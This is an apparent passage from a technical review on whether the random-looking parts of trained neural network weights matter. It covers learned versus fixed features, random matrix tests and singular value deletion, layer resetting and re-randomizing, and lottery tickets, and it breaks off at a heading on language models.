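These results assume particular input distributions, and fixed features might do better on others. In 2026, Feldman and colleagues asked whether learned features can keep their advantage when a method has to succeed under every distribution. Patel showed that they can, using a specialized algorithm that does not train a neural network. In October 2026, Barzilai proved the first such result for a network trained by gradient steps in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*.

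The inputs consist of m blocks of m² bits each. Each function in the class has one condition per block, such as "the first bit is 1 and the second is 0", and returns true if at least one block meets its condition. A linear readout on fixed features needs at least 2^(cm) features, for some positive constant c, to compute every function in the class, even if the features are designed for that class.

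Barzilai trains a two-layer ReLU network in which each hidden unit sees one block:

1. Draw small Gaussian inner weights, and draw the biases evenly from the range −2m² to 2m².
2. Take one gradient step on the hidden layer using only the sign of each gradient, so that every weight and bias changes by 1, −1 or 0. While calculating the gradient, add fresh random noise to the biases for each example.
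3. Freeze the hidden layer and train the readout by stochastic gradient descent.

For any input distribution, this reaches an expected error of at most ε in time at most exp(C·m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε)), where C is a constant. For large enough m, that is far less than 2^(cm). So within time R, the network can learn a class for which the number of fixed features required grows faster than any power of R.

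### The random bias that becomes a threshold

Barzilai's proof also shows which random values the trained network still uses. The network receives every bit together with its opposite, so a block has 2m² inputs, and exactly m² of them equal 1. Consider a hidden unit that, because of the noise, is on for only a few training examples, all with the label true. If its readout weight is positive, the gradient step adds 1 to the weight of every input that equals 1 in at least one of those examples. It also adds 1 to the bias and leaves the other weights alone. For a new input x, the unit's sum is then

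(b + m² + 1) − q(x) + w·x,

where b and w are the initial bias and weights, and q(x) counts the inputs that equal 1 in x but were 0 in all of the unit's examples.

For example, m = 2 for blocks of four bits. If the unit was on for 1010 and 1001, which agree only in their first two bits, q(x) is the number of those two bits that differ in a new input. With an initial bias of −3.5, the first term is −3.5 + 4 + 1 = 1.5. The term w·x is at most 1/16 in magnitude, so it can be ignored for now. The unit then outputs about 1.5 if both bits match, 0.5 if one differs and 0 if both differ. With an initial bias of −4.5, it would be on only if both matched. The random initial bias therefore still sets how many mismatches turn the unit off, although training determined which bits it checks.

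The initial weights also remain, in the small term w·x. The readout can combine units with many different thresholds to cancel the counts and keep only random ReLU features of w·x. These features are switched off wherever q(x) is too large, so the learned counting narrows down the inputs. On the remaining inputs, enough random features add up to a polynomial that distinguishes those that meet the condition from those that miss it by a few bits.

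The result is about very large problems. If every unstated constant were 1, the network's bound would drop below the bound for fixed features only when m was above ten million. As a function of the total number of bits, D = m³, the network's time grows roughly as exp(D^(2/9)), which is slower than exp(D^(1/3)) for fixed features but faster than any polynomial. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the fixed features must allow every function to be computed exactly, while the network may make some errors. Units with a suitable bias and noise are extremely rare, so the proof needs an enormous layer to ensure there are enough. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without the added noise, would also work.

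### Masks, scales and trained embeddings

The lower bounds apply when the features stay fixed or nearly fixed and training only sets the weights in their sum. They cover reservoirs with linear readouts, provided the inputs meet the theorems' assumptions. They also apply to very wide networks in which only the biases are trained, and to masks that remove whole units from a single hidden layer, because both behave much like trained readouts on fixed features.

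Masks on individual weights are different, because they change what a hidden unit responds to. Pensia and colleagues proved that a random network of moderate width contains a subnetwork that closely approximates a ReLU neuron for inputs of bounded length. A neuron d³ times steeper requires more precision, but the required width grows only logarithmically with that precision.

The bounds do not apply to trained scales and shifts if another nonlinear layer follows them. By Giannou and colleagues' argument, d random units that stay active can compute w*·x exactly, and a ReLU in a later layer then gives the target neuron's output. On bounded inputs, d trained scales can therefore replace exponentially many random features or exponentially large readout weights.

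Trained embeddings act even earlier, since they change the numbers that the first random matrix receives. Yehudai and Shamir's theorem covers networks with any fixed function after that matrix, but not those with a trained function before it. In Zhong and Andreas's modular addition task, whose inputs are not Gaussian, training the token embeddings and the readout, rather than the readout alone, raised accuracy from chance to perfect.

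## The view that random-looking structure in trained weights is noise

After one large gradient step, a weight matrix is roughly its random starting value plus a learned part of rank one. If a fully trained matrix were also a few learned directions plus leftover randomness, people could separate the two by examining it. Supporters of the noise view think this works for many networks, and that the random part does nothing useful. They use random matrix theory to predict what a purely random matrix looks like, and treat departures from that prediction as signs of learning.

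### Singular values and the Marchenko-Pastur law

Any matrix can be written as a sum,

W = ν₁u₁v₁ᵀ + ν₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the input directions vᵢ are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions uᵢ. The matrix turns an input along vᵢ into an output along uᵢ and multiplies its length by the singular value νᵢ. For example, the random weights of the earlier three-unit layer multiply the length of an input along (0.42, −0.91) by 1.56, and of one along (0.91, 0.42) by 1.17. Deleting a singular value means setting νᵢ to zero, so the layer ignores whatever its input contains along vᵢ.

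The singular values of a large random matrix are predictable even though its weights are not. Take a matrix whose shorter side is m and longer side is n, with independent weights of mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let σ̃ = σ√n. The Marchenko-Pastur law, published in 1967, gives the density of its singular values as

P(ν) = (n/m) · √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πσ̃²ν)

between the edges ν± = σ̃(1 ± √(m/n)), and zero outside them.

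A 512 × 512 matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 1/√512 has a σ̃ of 1 and edges at 0 and 2. The key matrices in Meta's language model Llama 3 8B are 1,024 × 4,096, so √(m/n) is ½. If their weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, σ̃ would be 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 and the edges would be 0.64 and 1.92. Singular values beyond the edges are outliers. A rectangular matrix can have outliers at both ends, but a square matrix can have them only above the upper edge because its lower edge is zero.

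### Tests of randomness on trained weights

Thamm and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10. After training, most singular values of the second hidden layer's weights still followed a Marchenko-Pastur curve close to the original one, with some larger values beyond it. This match is weaker evidence because they had to fit the curve's parameters to the trained matrix, so they ran three more tests whose predictions have no adjustable parameters.

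One test measures the gaps between neighboring singular values, rescaled so that the average gap is 1. Small gaps are rare in a random matrix. A gap of size s has the density (πs/2)·exp(−πs²/4), so only 0.8% of gaps are smaller than 0.1, compared with 9.5% if the values were scattered independently. The trained layer's gaps fitted this formula well. A random matrix would deviate from it at least as much 40% of the time.

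Another test counts the singular values in longer stretches of the spectrum. In a stretch that contains ten on average, the count for a random matrix has a standard deviation of about 0.95, compared with 3.2 for independent values. The trained layer again behaved much like a random one.

The last test examines the singular vectors. In a random matrix, the entries of a singular vector of length m follow the Porter-Thomas distribution, a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, which is 0.044 for 512 entries. Most vectors in the trained layer were consistent with this distribution, and only those with the largest singular values clearly deviated from it. Thamm and colleagues found broadly similar results in AlexNet and VGG19, two large image classifiers.

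Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, looked for the point where the vectors stop looking random. For a first layer with 3,072 inputs and 1,024 units, the formula gives an upper edge of 1.93 at initialization. After training, the vectors began to fail the test at a singular value of about 2.3, so only the top 14.3% showed signs of learning.

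Language models can have similar spectra. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) examined GPT-2's 768-dimensional token embeddings and found roughly 10 to 30 outliers above a smooth bulk that it treats as noise. It fitted the bulk with a generalized Marchenko-Pastur law that allows more variation in some directions than in others. Training could have produced those differences, so this match is weaker evidence of leftover randomness.

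### Deleting small singular values

Stronger support for the noise view comes from experiments that delete the random-looking part of the weights. Staats and colleagues set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest. In a convolutional layer of a small image classifier, they could remove about 90% of the singular values before accuracy on the training images fell. In VGG19 and AlexNet, accuracy on new images also depended only on the largest singular values.

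In another network, trained with 40% of its labels wrong, removing about 90% of the singular values from the hidden layers even raised accuracy on new images, by up to 2.5 percentage points. The removed part had apparently helped the network memorize the wrong labels.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported similar gains in language models. Deleting small singular values from selected matrices improved accuracy on some tasks without further training. *VeFA* (2025) states the general assumption explicitly, describing directions with tiny singular values as "unlikely to encode stable, semantically meaningful information." It reports that in three pretrained models, roughly the top two-thirds of the singular values account for more than 99% of the spectral energy (the sum of all the squared singular values).

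That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top two-thirds of the singular values hold 97% of the energy even in a square matrix of pure noise, by the Marchenko-Pastur law. The top tenth holds 31%, and the bottom tenth less than 0.1%. Deleting the smallest singular values therefore hardly changes a square matrix, whether or not they do anything important. A fair comparison between parts of the spectrum has to account for the size of the singular values as well as their number.

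*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) is more cautious about the theory behind such deletions. It writes each trained matrix as a random part plus a structured part, but calls this a modeling device and does not claim that trained vision transformers have this form.

### Heavy-tailed spectra

As Thamm and colleagues recount, Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found a clear boundary between signal and noise only in the trained matrices of smaller or older networks. In modern networks, Martin and Mahoney reported that the large eigenvalues λ (squared singular values) followed a power law, with a density proportional to λ^(−α). If α is 3, for example, a quarter as many eigenvalues lie above 2λ as above λ, anywhere in the tail. Such a spectrum resembles that of a random matrix with heavy-tailed entries, and it has no natural point at which noise ends and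 signal begins. Martin and colleagues later used the exponent to estimate, without test data, how good a pretrained network is.

Thamm and colleagues checked this with the Hill estimator, which measures the exponent separately in each part of the tail. A true power law would give the same value throughout. In VGG19, the estimate was about 1 for intermediate singular values and about 2 for the largest. Statistical tests ruled out a simple power law in six of eight matrices from four networks. They conclude that the tails are heavy but generally do not follow a single power law.

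This makes the exponent less meaningful, but it does little to support the claim that the bulk is useless. In both accounts, learned information is in the large singular values, and fitting a curve to the tail can't show what the rest of the matrix does.

### Informative singular values below the random range

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats and colleagues found signs of learning among the smallest singular values too. In the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B, the query, key and value matrices had outliers above the range expected of a random matrix. In BERT and Pythia, the up-projection, which expands the signal inside each MLP, had outliers above and below that range. Llama had outliers below the range in its up-projections and in its key and value matrices, which are rectangular.

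To check whether these outliers reflected anything in the data, they ran text through the models and found the main directions f_j in which each layer's inputs varied. They then computed, for each singular vector v_k, its best match among those directions,

O_k = max_j (v_k · f_j).

A perfect match scores 1, and a random vector in BERT's 768 dimensions would typically have a best match of about 0.12. The outliers at both ends of one up-projection scored above 0.5, while the overlap was much lower inside the random range. In Pythia, the overlap at the small end appeared only in the later stages of pretraining.

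A small singular value can matter because every singular value of a rectangular random matrix starts well above zero, and training can shrink one to change how much its direction contributes relative to the others. A small singular value can also pass on a sizable signal if the layer's inputs vary greatly along its direction.

Staats and colleagues then divided Pythia's singular values into tenths by size. They deleted one tenth at a time from all matrices of one type and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books. Deleting the largest tenth did a lot of damage in every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller values did less damage. In the up-projections and the down-projections, which shrink the signal again, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. The final version of the paper reports that deleting values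 outside the random range raised perplexity far more than deleting values inside it.

These results refute the idea that small singular values are always unimportant, but they do not show that the bulk matters, because the informative small values lie below the random range and are therefore outliers. The comparison supports a revised noise view, in which both ends of the spectrum contain what the model learned and the middle can be ignored.

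*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes two related findings. Hsu and colleagues (2022) found that deleting the smallest tenth of each layer's singular values in a fine-tuned BERT did as much harm as deleting the second-largest tenth. Cancedda (2024) found that deleting the smallest 5% of the directions in an unembedding matrix could raise the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions.

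Staats and colleagues tried to reconcile Hsu's result with Sharma's by experimenting with BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the model's accuracy, but deleting the smallest tenth after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. According to the final version of their paper, the smallest tenth was in some cases the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning makes small singular values important.

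Another possible explanation is that a model can learn to compensate for losing singular values before fine-tuning, but not after. The order of the two steps would then affect accuracy even if the small values had been important all along. The paper's own results for Pythia, tested without fine-tuning, show that some small singular values already matter after pretraining.

### Why random-looking weights can still matter

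Tests of randomness measure whether a matrix resembles a typical draw from a distribution, not whether the network depends on the matrix. Every test described above would correctly classify the inner layers of Zhong and Andreas's random transformers as noise, but the models could not work without those layers.

Staats and colleagues showed this directly in an appendix. They trained an image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random initial weights. It reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.5% when every layer was trained. In both networks, they then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the frozen one fell to chance. The later layers of the frozen network evidently relied on details of a random signal that the deletion destroyed.

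They found a milder version of this in a network trained in the lazy regime. Deleting the smallest 20% of singular values from its three hidden layers significantly reduced its accuracy, while the same deletion had a negligible effect on an ordinary network. Two of those layers have square weight matrices, and in a random square matrix the smallest 20% hold less than 1% of the energy.

A matrix can also pass the tests even though it contains learned information. In the lazy network of Thamm and colleagues, the second hidden layer had an almost unchanged Marchenko-Pastur spectrum, and its singular vectors all looked random. Resetting that layer to its initial values lowered the network's accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%. Training had therefore changed the layer usefully, but the change was too small compared with the random weights for the tests to detect.

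Thamm and colleagues also subtracted the initial weights from the trained ones and tested the difference, which consisted entirely of changes made by training. Its overall spectrum did not follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, and the singular vectors for its largest singular values were not random. But the gaps between its singular values still matched the formula for a random matrix. That formula holds for a very wide range of matrices, so a match is weak evidence of where the weights came from.

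Random matrix theory explains how learned structure can be hidden. Suppose training adds a rank-one part of strength s to a large square random matrix whose singular values lie between 0 and 2. If s is above 1, an outlier singular value appears at s + 1/s, so a strength of 1.5 produces one at about 2.17. If s is 0.9, no outlier appears. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a threshold, known as the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché transition. A matrix could therefore contain learned directions that are all too weak to produce outliers.

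The experiments with wrong labels may be an example. Staats and colleagues trained the small convolutional classifier on completely random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. Accuracy on the training images dropped sharply once they deleted more than 30% of one layer's singular values, whereas with correct labels they could delete about 90% before it did. They concluded that the network had stored the memorized labels mainly in intermediate singular values, whose vectors looked random. Such information is noise for predicting the labels of new images, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the network has memorized.

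Singular values also leave out the directions they belong to, so two matrices with identical spectra can do completely different things. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that starting a model with weights that copy only the scale or coarse spectral shape of pretrained weights does not reliably improve training, while reusing the pretrained weights themselves remained competitive.

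The signs of a trained network's weights also look random. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) replaced every weight in several pretrained models with 1 or −1 according to its sign. The singular values of the resulting matrices were nearly indistinguishable from those of matrices of random signs. They also trained a transformer from scratch and found that well under half of its weights changed sign. About half would have changed if the final signs were independent of the initial ones.

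Most of the apparent randomness was therefore left over from initialization. Sakai and Ichikawa explain that a weight has to pass through zero to change sign, and small updates rarely move it that far. If h bounds the chance that a weight comes close to zero, and g bounds the chance that it returns there after moving away, the chance of at least k full sign changes is at most about h·g^(k−1). Both bounds shrank as they increased the model size from about 30 million to over 10 billion weights.

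The signs are still necessary, as Zhou and colleagues' experiments with pruned networks showed. Sakai and Ichikawa treat them as the main obstacle to compressing a model below one bit per weight, because the signs have almost no pattern that would allow a shorter description.

### Deleting the bulk and replacing it

Deleting the bulk tests whether a network needs it, but a drop in performance can have several causes. The bulk might contain learned information. It might be purely random, with other layers adapted to its particular values. Or the network might need only some random mixture of the right size, for example to keep its signals at a workable scale.

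To tell these apart, one could keep the outliers and the bulk's singular values but give the bulk new random directions, at right angles to those of the outliers. If the initial weights are available, one could also reset the bulk to its initial values. The expected results differ as follows.

| Role of the bulk | Delete it | Replace it with a fresh draw | Restore its initial values |
|---|---|---|---|
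| None | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Any random mixture of the right size will do | Worse | Little change | Little change |
| Other layers have adapted to this draw | Worse | Worse | Little change |
| It contains learned information | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Recent experiments have mostly used deletion. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, deleted singular values from the attention matrices of several language models. They estimated the upper edge of the random range for each matrix and counted the singular values above it as signal. They then deleted either all of these values or an equal number chosen at random from below the edge. The table shows the models' accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%, 25% and 50%.

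| Model and deleted singular values | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, none | 81.4% | 62.7% | 82.3% |
| Mistral 7B, all above the cutoff | 25.6% | 26.9% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, none | 76.0% | 45.8% | 79.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, equal number below the cutoff | 71.0% | 32.9% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 82.1% | 66.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, value matrices only, below the cutoff | 64.9% | 25.4% | 77.9% |

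Mistral's collapse is weaker evidence than it seems that outliers hold nearly everything the model learned, because the cutoff is too low to separate outliers from noise. For a square matrix, the cutoff equals twice the median squared singular value, which is well inside the random range. A purely random square matrix would have about 31% of its singular values above it, or roughly 1,290 out of 4,096. Llama 2 has an average of 1,519 above the cutoff in its query matrices and 1,393 in its attention-output matrices, so most of these "outliers" may belong to the bulk. In Mistral, the deletion removed about a third of the singular values in the attention matrices, including the largest.

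The low cutoff makes the Llama 2 result more informative because it ensures that the deleted values came from the bulk. They cannot have been small outliers either, because all of Llama 2's attention matrices are square. The bulk clearly contributes to the model's performance, since deleting these values removed more than half of its margin over guessing on MMLU, a test of knowledge, although they held only about 9% of the energy.

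Deleting 21% of the singular values in Llama 3's value matrices reduced its MMLU score to chance. This effect is larger but harder to interpret, because the deletion may have removed informative singular values below the random range. Singular values can fall there because the matrices are rectangular, and Staats and colleagues had found informative ones there in the value matrices of the closely related Llama 3.1.

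Dewage and colleagues conclude that the bulk contains "secondary learned structure." Deleting the bulk can't establish this on its own, because deleting a random bulk that other layers had adapted to would cause the same damage. Neither they nor Staats and colleagues replaced the bulk with a fresh random draw, so the Llama 2 result rules out only the first row of the table of possible roles.

### Attention-output matrices

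The matrix that combines the outputs of all the heads in an attention layer is a good test case for the noise view. In the middle layers of Pythia and Llama that Staats and colleagues examined most closely, this matrix's singular values stayed within the random range, and its singular vectors did not noticeably overlap with the main directions of its input. The researchers take this as a sign that these matrices learned little. In Pythia, deleting parts of these matrices did less damage than deleting parts of other matrices, but removing the largest tenth of their singular values still raised perplexity considerably.

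These matrices changed from their initial state during training. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia's attention-output matrix in the same layer overlapped with the main directions of its input, but it lost this overlap later in training. A matrix that looks random at the end of training can therefore have had visible structure earlier.

These matrices also contain patterns that their singular values do not reveal. Each row of an attention-output matrix determines what the layer adds to one entry of the model's state. Dewage and colleagues looked for rows that were much longer than average and found that in Llama 3 8B, the row for entry 4,055 stood out in 30 of the 32 layers. The same row would almost never stand out in so many independent random matrices. A row can be somewhat longer than the others without producing an outlier singular value, so a spectral test can easily miss it.

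The matrices also strongly affect what the rest of the model receives. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of activations, an estimate of how many dimensions a signal uses. They found that attention outputs used about 60% of the available dimensions and MLP outputs about 90%, and traced much of the difference to the attention-output matrix. A random square matrix would reduce the effective rank of an evenly spread signal to about 80% of the available dimensions, so part of this effect may not have been learned.

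In Llama 3 8B, Dewage and colleagues deleted 36% of the singular values of the attention-output matrices, chosen at random from those below their cutoff. Accuracy fell from 66.0% to 60.6% on MMLU and from 82.1% to 78.9% on HellaSwag. Both scores remained far above chance, though deleting more of the bulk might lower them further.

If the model needs these matrices, their random-looking spectra don't justify leaving them out of an explanation. Useful learning could also have happened in the value matrices, which supply the input to the attention-output matrix. Within a head, there is no nonlinearity between the two, so training could adapt the value matrix to an output matrix that stays mostly random. The learned structure would then be visible in the product of the two matrices, even if the output matrix looked like noise on its own.

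## Whether the particular random draw matters

Replacing a layer's weights after training can show whether the rest of the network depends on the particular random values that layer started with. Resetting the layer restores its initial values, while re-randomizing it draws new values from the same distribution. If the network still works after resetting but fails after re-randomizing, it depends on the layer's initial random values but not on what the layer learned in training.

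### Replacing one layer at a time

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) ran both tests on image classifiers. They saved the weights before training and after every pass through the data. After training, they replaced only one layer's weights and measured the error on new images without retraining.

Their simplest network classified MNIST digits with three hidden layers of 256 units and an output layer. Replacing any one layer's trained weights with a new random draw reduced accuracy to chance. Returning the first hidden layer to its original random weights also did serious damage, but doing the same to any one of the other three layers made little difference, even though it erased everything that layer had learned.

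This is almost the reverse of a random-features model, because the essential training happened in the first layer and even the readout could be reset to its random initial values.

Small weight changes during training do not consistently explain why the upper layers tolerate resetting. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between how far a layer's weights had moved and how much harm resetting did. In a 16-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the layers that tolerated resetting had moved less on average, and in a 50-layer ResNet the relation was weak.

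Resetting an upper layer did less harm in wider networks, though width helped less on CIFAR-10, the harder task, than on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wide network on an easy task can rely on its first layer and use the rest as random projections. In the VGG networks, more layers were sensitive to resetting, mostly those near the input.

A ResNet consists of several stages, each made of blocks with skip connections. Its sensitive layers were spread throughout the network, and each stage behaved somewhat like a small network. The table shows the error on new images before and after resetting one block, averaged over all blocks except the first in each stage.

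| Network | CIFAR-10, trained | CIFAR-10, one block reset | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, one block reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 32.8% | 33.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 31.7% | 32.4% |

Resetting did the most harm in the shallowest of these networks and on the harder task. The averages also don't show how much the effect varied between blocks, especially in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) reset individual convolutional layers in an 18-layer ResNet and found that most resets had little effect on the training error, but a few layers were critical.

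Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization and a penalty on large weights. For many of its layers, restoring the weights from after the first pass through the data did more harm than restoring the initial weights. The weights had moved a long way during that first pass and ended training closer to their initial values.

### Why a fresh draw breaks the network

Training fits each layer to the signals it receives from the layer before, and a different draw produces different signals. Suppose W and W′ are two independent draws for a layer of 256 units, and both receive the same input x. Leaving out ReLU, the entries of Wx and W′x are independent Gaussian numbers, so the two outputs point in unrelated directions. The cosine of the angle between them is

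(Wx · W′x)/(‖Wx‖ ‖W′x‖).

The cosine's average is zero. If we choose coordinates in which W′x points along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's 256 entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/256. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√256 = 1/16, or about 0.06.

Suppose a trained unit in the next layer recognizes the digit in x because its weights have a cosine of 0.5 with Wx. Their cosine with W′x will typically have a magnitude of about 0.06 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The unit's sum shrinks to about an eighth of its original size and no longer indicates which digit is in the image.

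With ReLU, the cosine between the two outputs rises to about 1/π, or 0.32, because no activation can be negative. But a single random layer gives the same value for two inputs at right angles, according to the angle formula of Giryes and colleagues. So after a new draw, the output that the next layer receives for a familiar image is about as similar to the old output as an unrelated image's would be.

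The information about the input is still there. If the layer also has 256 inputs, then without ReLU,

Wx = (WW′⁻¹)W′x,

so multiplying the new output by the fixed matrix WW′⁻¹ would repair the network completely. The new draw is as good as the old one, but the next layer has the wrong weights for it.

A network can fail even if its random units stay the same and only their order changes. In the earlier three-unit network, the input (2, 1) gives activations of 0, 0.2 and 2.6, and the output weights 0.7, −0.4 and 0.3 combine these into an output of 0.70. If units A and C trade places but the output weights stay where they are, the output becomes 0.7 × 2.6 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.74.

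Resetting a layer to its initial weights changes its output much less than a fresh draw does. Let W be the initial weights and Δ the change from training, so that the trained layer outputs Wx + Δx. If Δx is half as long as Wx and at right angles to it, the cosine between the trained output and the reset one is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. Even if Δx is as long as Wx, the cosine is 0.71, more than eleven times the typical value for a fresh draw. A layer can therefore change a good deal in training and still produce a recognizable output after resetting. The network may still not work, because later layers may depend on the part that training added, as they evidently did for the first layer of the MNIST network.

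### Why residual blocks tolerate both tests

In ResNets, the blocks that tolerated resetting also tolerated re-randomizing, but the final linear layer tolerated only resetting. Zhang and colleagues think the skip connections may be responsible. A residual block outputs x + F(x), where x is its input and F(x) is what its layers compute, so a new draw replaces only F(x). If F(x) is a fifth as long as x, and its old and new versions are at right angles to x and to each other, the cosine between the old and new outputs is 1/1.04, or about 0.96, so the next block still receives nearly the signal it was trained on.

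The first block of each stage is different because it changes the size of the signal, so its skip connection can't simply copy the input. On ImageNet, many ordinary blocks became sensitive in smaller networks such as ResNet-18, presumably because each block had to contribute more.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced several blocks at once, while testing whether randomness could protect a network against deliberately misleading images. Their ResNet had four stages of four blocks, with four spare sets of random weights for each block. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.6% when one block had random weights, and to 88.2% when one block in every stage did.

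Therefore, if a network still works after its random weights are redrawn, that is weak evidence that the weights do something useful. These blocks may have contributed so little that almost any small signal would have worked as well. The upper layers of the MNIST network are stronger evidence, because the network could produce an answer only through them, and they worked with one set of random values but not another.

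### Resetting many layers together

Layers that can each be reset alone with little harm generally cannot be reset together without more damage. In an MNIST network with five hidden layers, resetting every layer above the first did serious damage. Resetting two out of every three layers did slightly less, and resetting every other layer left the network largely intact. In the deeper ResNets, too, resetting all the blocks except the first in each stage did much more harm than resetting every other block.

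Small changes to the signal may add up. If each reset layer's output had a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original, and the changes were unrelated, five reset layers in a row would reduce the similarity to about 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Trained layers between the reset ones might correct some of the error, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

The result also limits their argument that a network in which many layers can be reset has fewer effective parameters than its size suggests, which could help explain why very large networks do well on new data. The argument applies only to layers that can all be reset at the same time, and in their examples that was at most about half the layers.

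### Lottery tickets and their original values

A draw can also matter as the starting point for training. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin call a pruned network a winning ticket if it can train from its initial values to the full network's accuracy at least as quickly as the full network does. Unlike a strong lottery ticket, a winning ticket still needs training.

The experiment used the pruning method described earlier, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round. It then tested whether the initial weights mattered by giving the same pruned network new random ones.

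One MNIST experiment used a network with 266,000 weights. When pruned to 21% of its weights, the network learned 2.51 times faster from its original random starting values than from new ones, and was half a percentage point more accurate. As more weights were removed, accuracy fell below that of the full network at about 21% remaining with new values, but not until about 3% with the original ones.

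The surviving weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they had not started close to their final values. Frankle and Carbin suggest that the original values may instead put the network in a region where gradient descent works well.

The original values had a less reliable advantage in deeper networks. When Frankle and Carbin trained VGG-19 with its usual large step size, the original values were no better than new ones. The advantage returned when they used smaller steps or increased the step size gradually at the start. Zhuang Liu and colleagues had reported in 2019 that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights, have the rest reset to new random values, and still train to full accuracy. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but found that the original values did much better when pruning left as little as 1.5% of the weights.

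A mask might fail on a new draw partly because the useful units develop in different places. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. They trained two networks from different draws, matched units that responded similarly to the same images, and rearranged the first network's mask to fit the second. In ResNet-20, the rearranged mask gave better accuracy than the unaltered one at every width they tried, and the gap grew as they removed more weights. Much of the mask's apparent dependence on the original numbers therefore came from the positions of the units.

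Neither the original ticket nor the rearranged mask worked well in ResNet-20 when training restarted from the initial weights. Both did better when it restarted from weights saved after some training. In networks of this size, the mask seems to fit the path training takes better than it fits the initial random values.

### Masks chosen before training

Some methods choose which weights to remove before training. SNIP, for example, uses the initial gradients to estimate which weights could be removed with the least effect on the loss. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested four such methods on several image classifiers. After each method had chosen its mask, the set of weights to keep, they gave those weights new random values, and the networks trained just as well. Accuracy also stayed the same or improved when they shuffled each mask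 within its layer. The masks helped only by setting how many weights to remove from each layer.

This seems to contradict the lottery-ticket results, but these masks were also worse. The best of these methods could remove up to 59% of VGG-16's weights without reducing its accuracy, while pruning after training could remove 93.1%. The researchers then applied three of the methods partway through training instead. The networks were more accurate, and replacing or shuffling their values now reduced that accuracy. The dependence on particular weights evidently develops as the network trains.

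*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) looks for an explanation in the distribution of the surviving weights. In ResNet-20, giving these weights new values changed their distribution only about a third as much as pruning at random did. Singh and Liu do not consider this a full explanation. Frankle and Carbin's tickets did worse when they also received new values from the original distribution, so the same measurement on those tickets would be a useful check.

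### What a ticket inherits from its initialization

In most networks it is hard to see what the original values contribute. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained small networks on a task where this contribution is visible. The networks compute whether a logical formula is true. Each formula has several clauses of four inputs each, and it is true if all four inputs of at least one clause are on.

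The weights of a trained network look disordered, but multiplying them by the matrix that encodes the inputs shows how each hidden unit responds to each input. Units that provide evidence for a clause respond positively to all four of their inputs, while units that count against the formula respond positively to one and negatively to three.

Random weights produce some of these patterns by chance. If each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, a unit responds positively to all four inputs of a clause with probability 1/16, and to exactly three with probability 4/16. Nearly a third of such units therefore have at most one wrong sign before training.

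Bebchuk and Shavit compared two masks that each kept half of the weights in a layer of 32 hidden units, one random and one from a trained network. When retrained from the same initial values, the network reached 73.6% accuracy with the random mask and 76.7% with the other, compared with 77.1% for the full network.

With either mask, 37% of all combinations of a unit and a clause started with a near-correct pattern. But the better mask, which came from the trained network, more often had these patterns in the places where the retrained network eventually formed a correct one. Of those places, 69% had started at most one sign away from correct, compared with 55% with the random mask.

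The mask also helps create these patterns. Because the encoding spreads each input over many weights, removing one weight changes how a unit responds to many inputs. In one example, a mask that kept a quarter of the initial weights gave 85.6% accuracy before retraining and 96.3% after retraining.

In this setting, a ticket consists of a mask and the weight values it was chosen for. When Bebchuk and Shavit redrew the surviving weights, the mask lost part of its advantage. But the original draw did not determine every detail of the solution. During retraining, the pattern for a clause often formed in a different unit than in the full network. Bebchuk and Shavit compare their result to a cancer treatment that works in mice, because nobody knows how much of it applies to large networks.

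### Tests on language models

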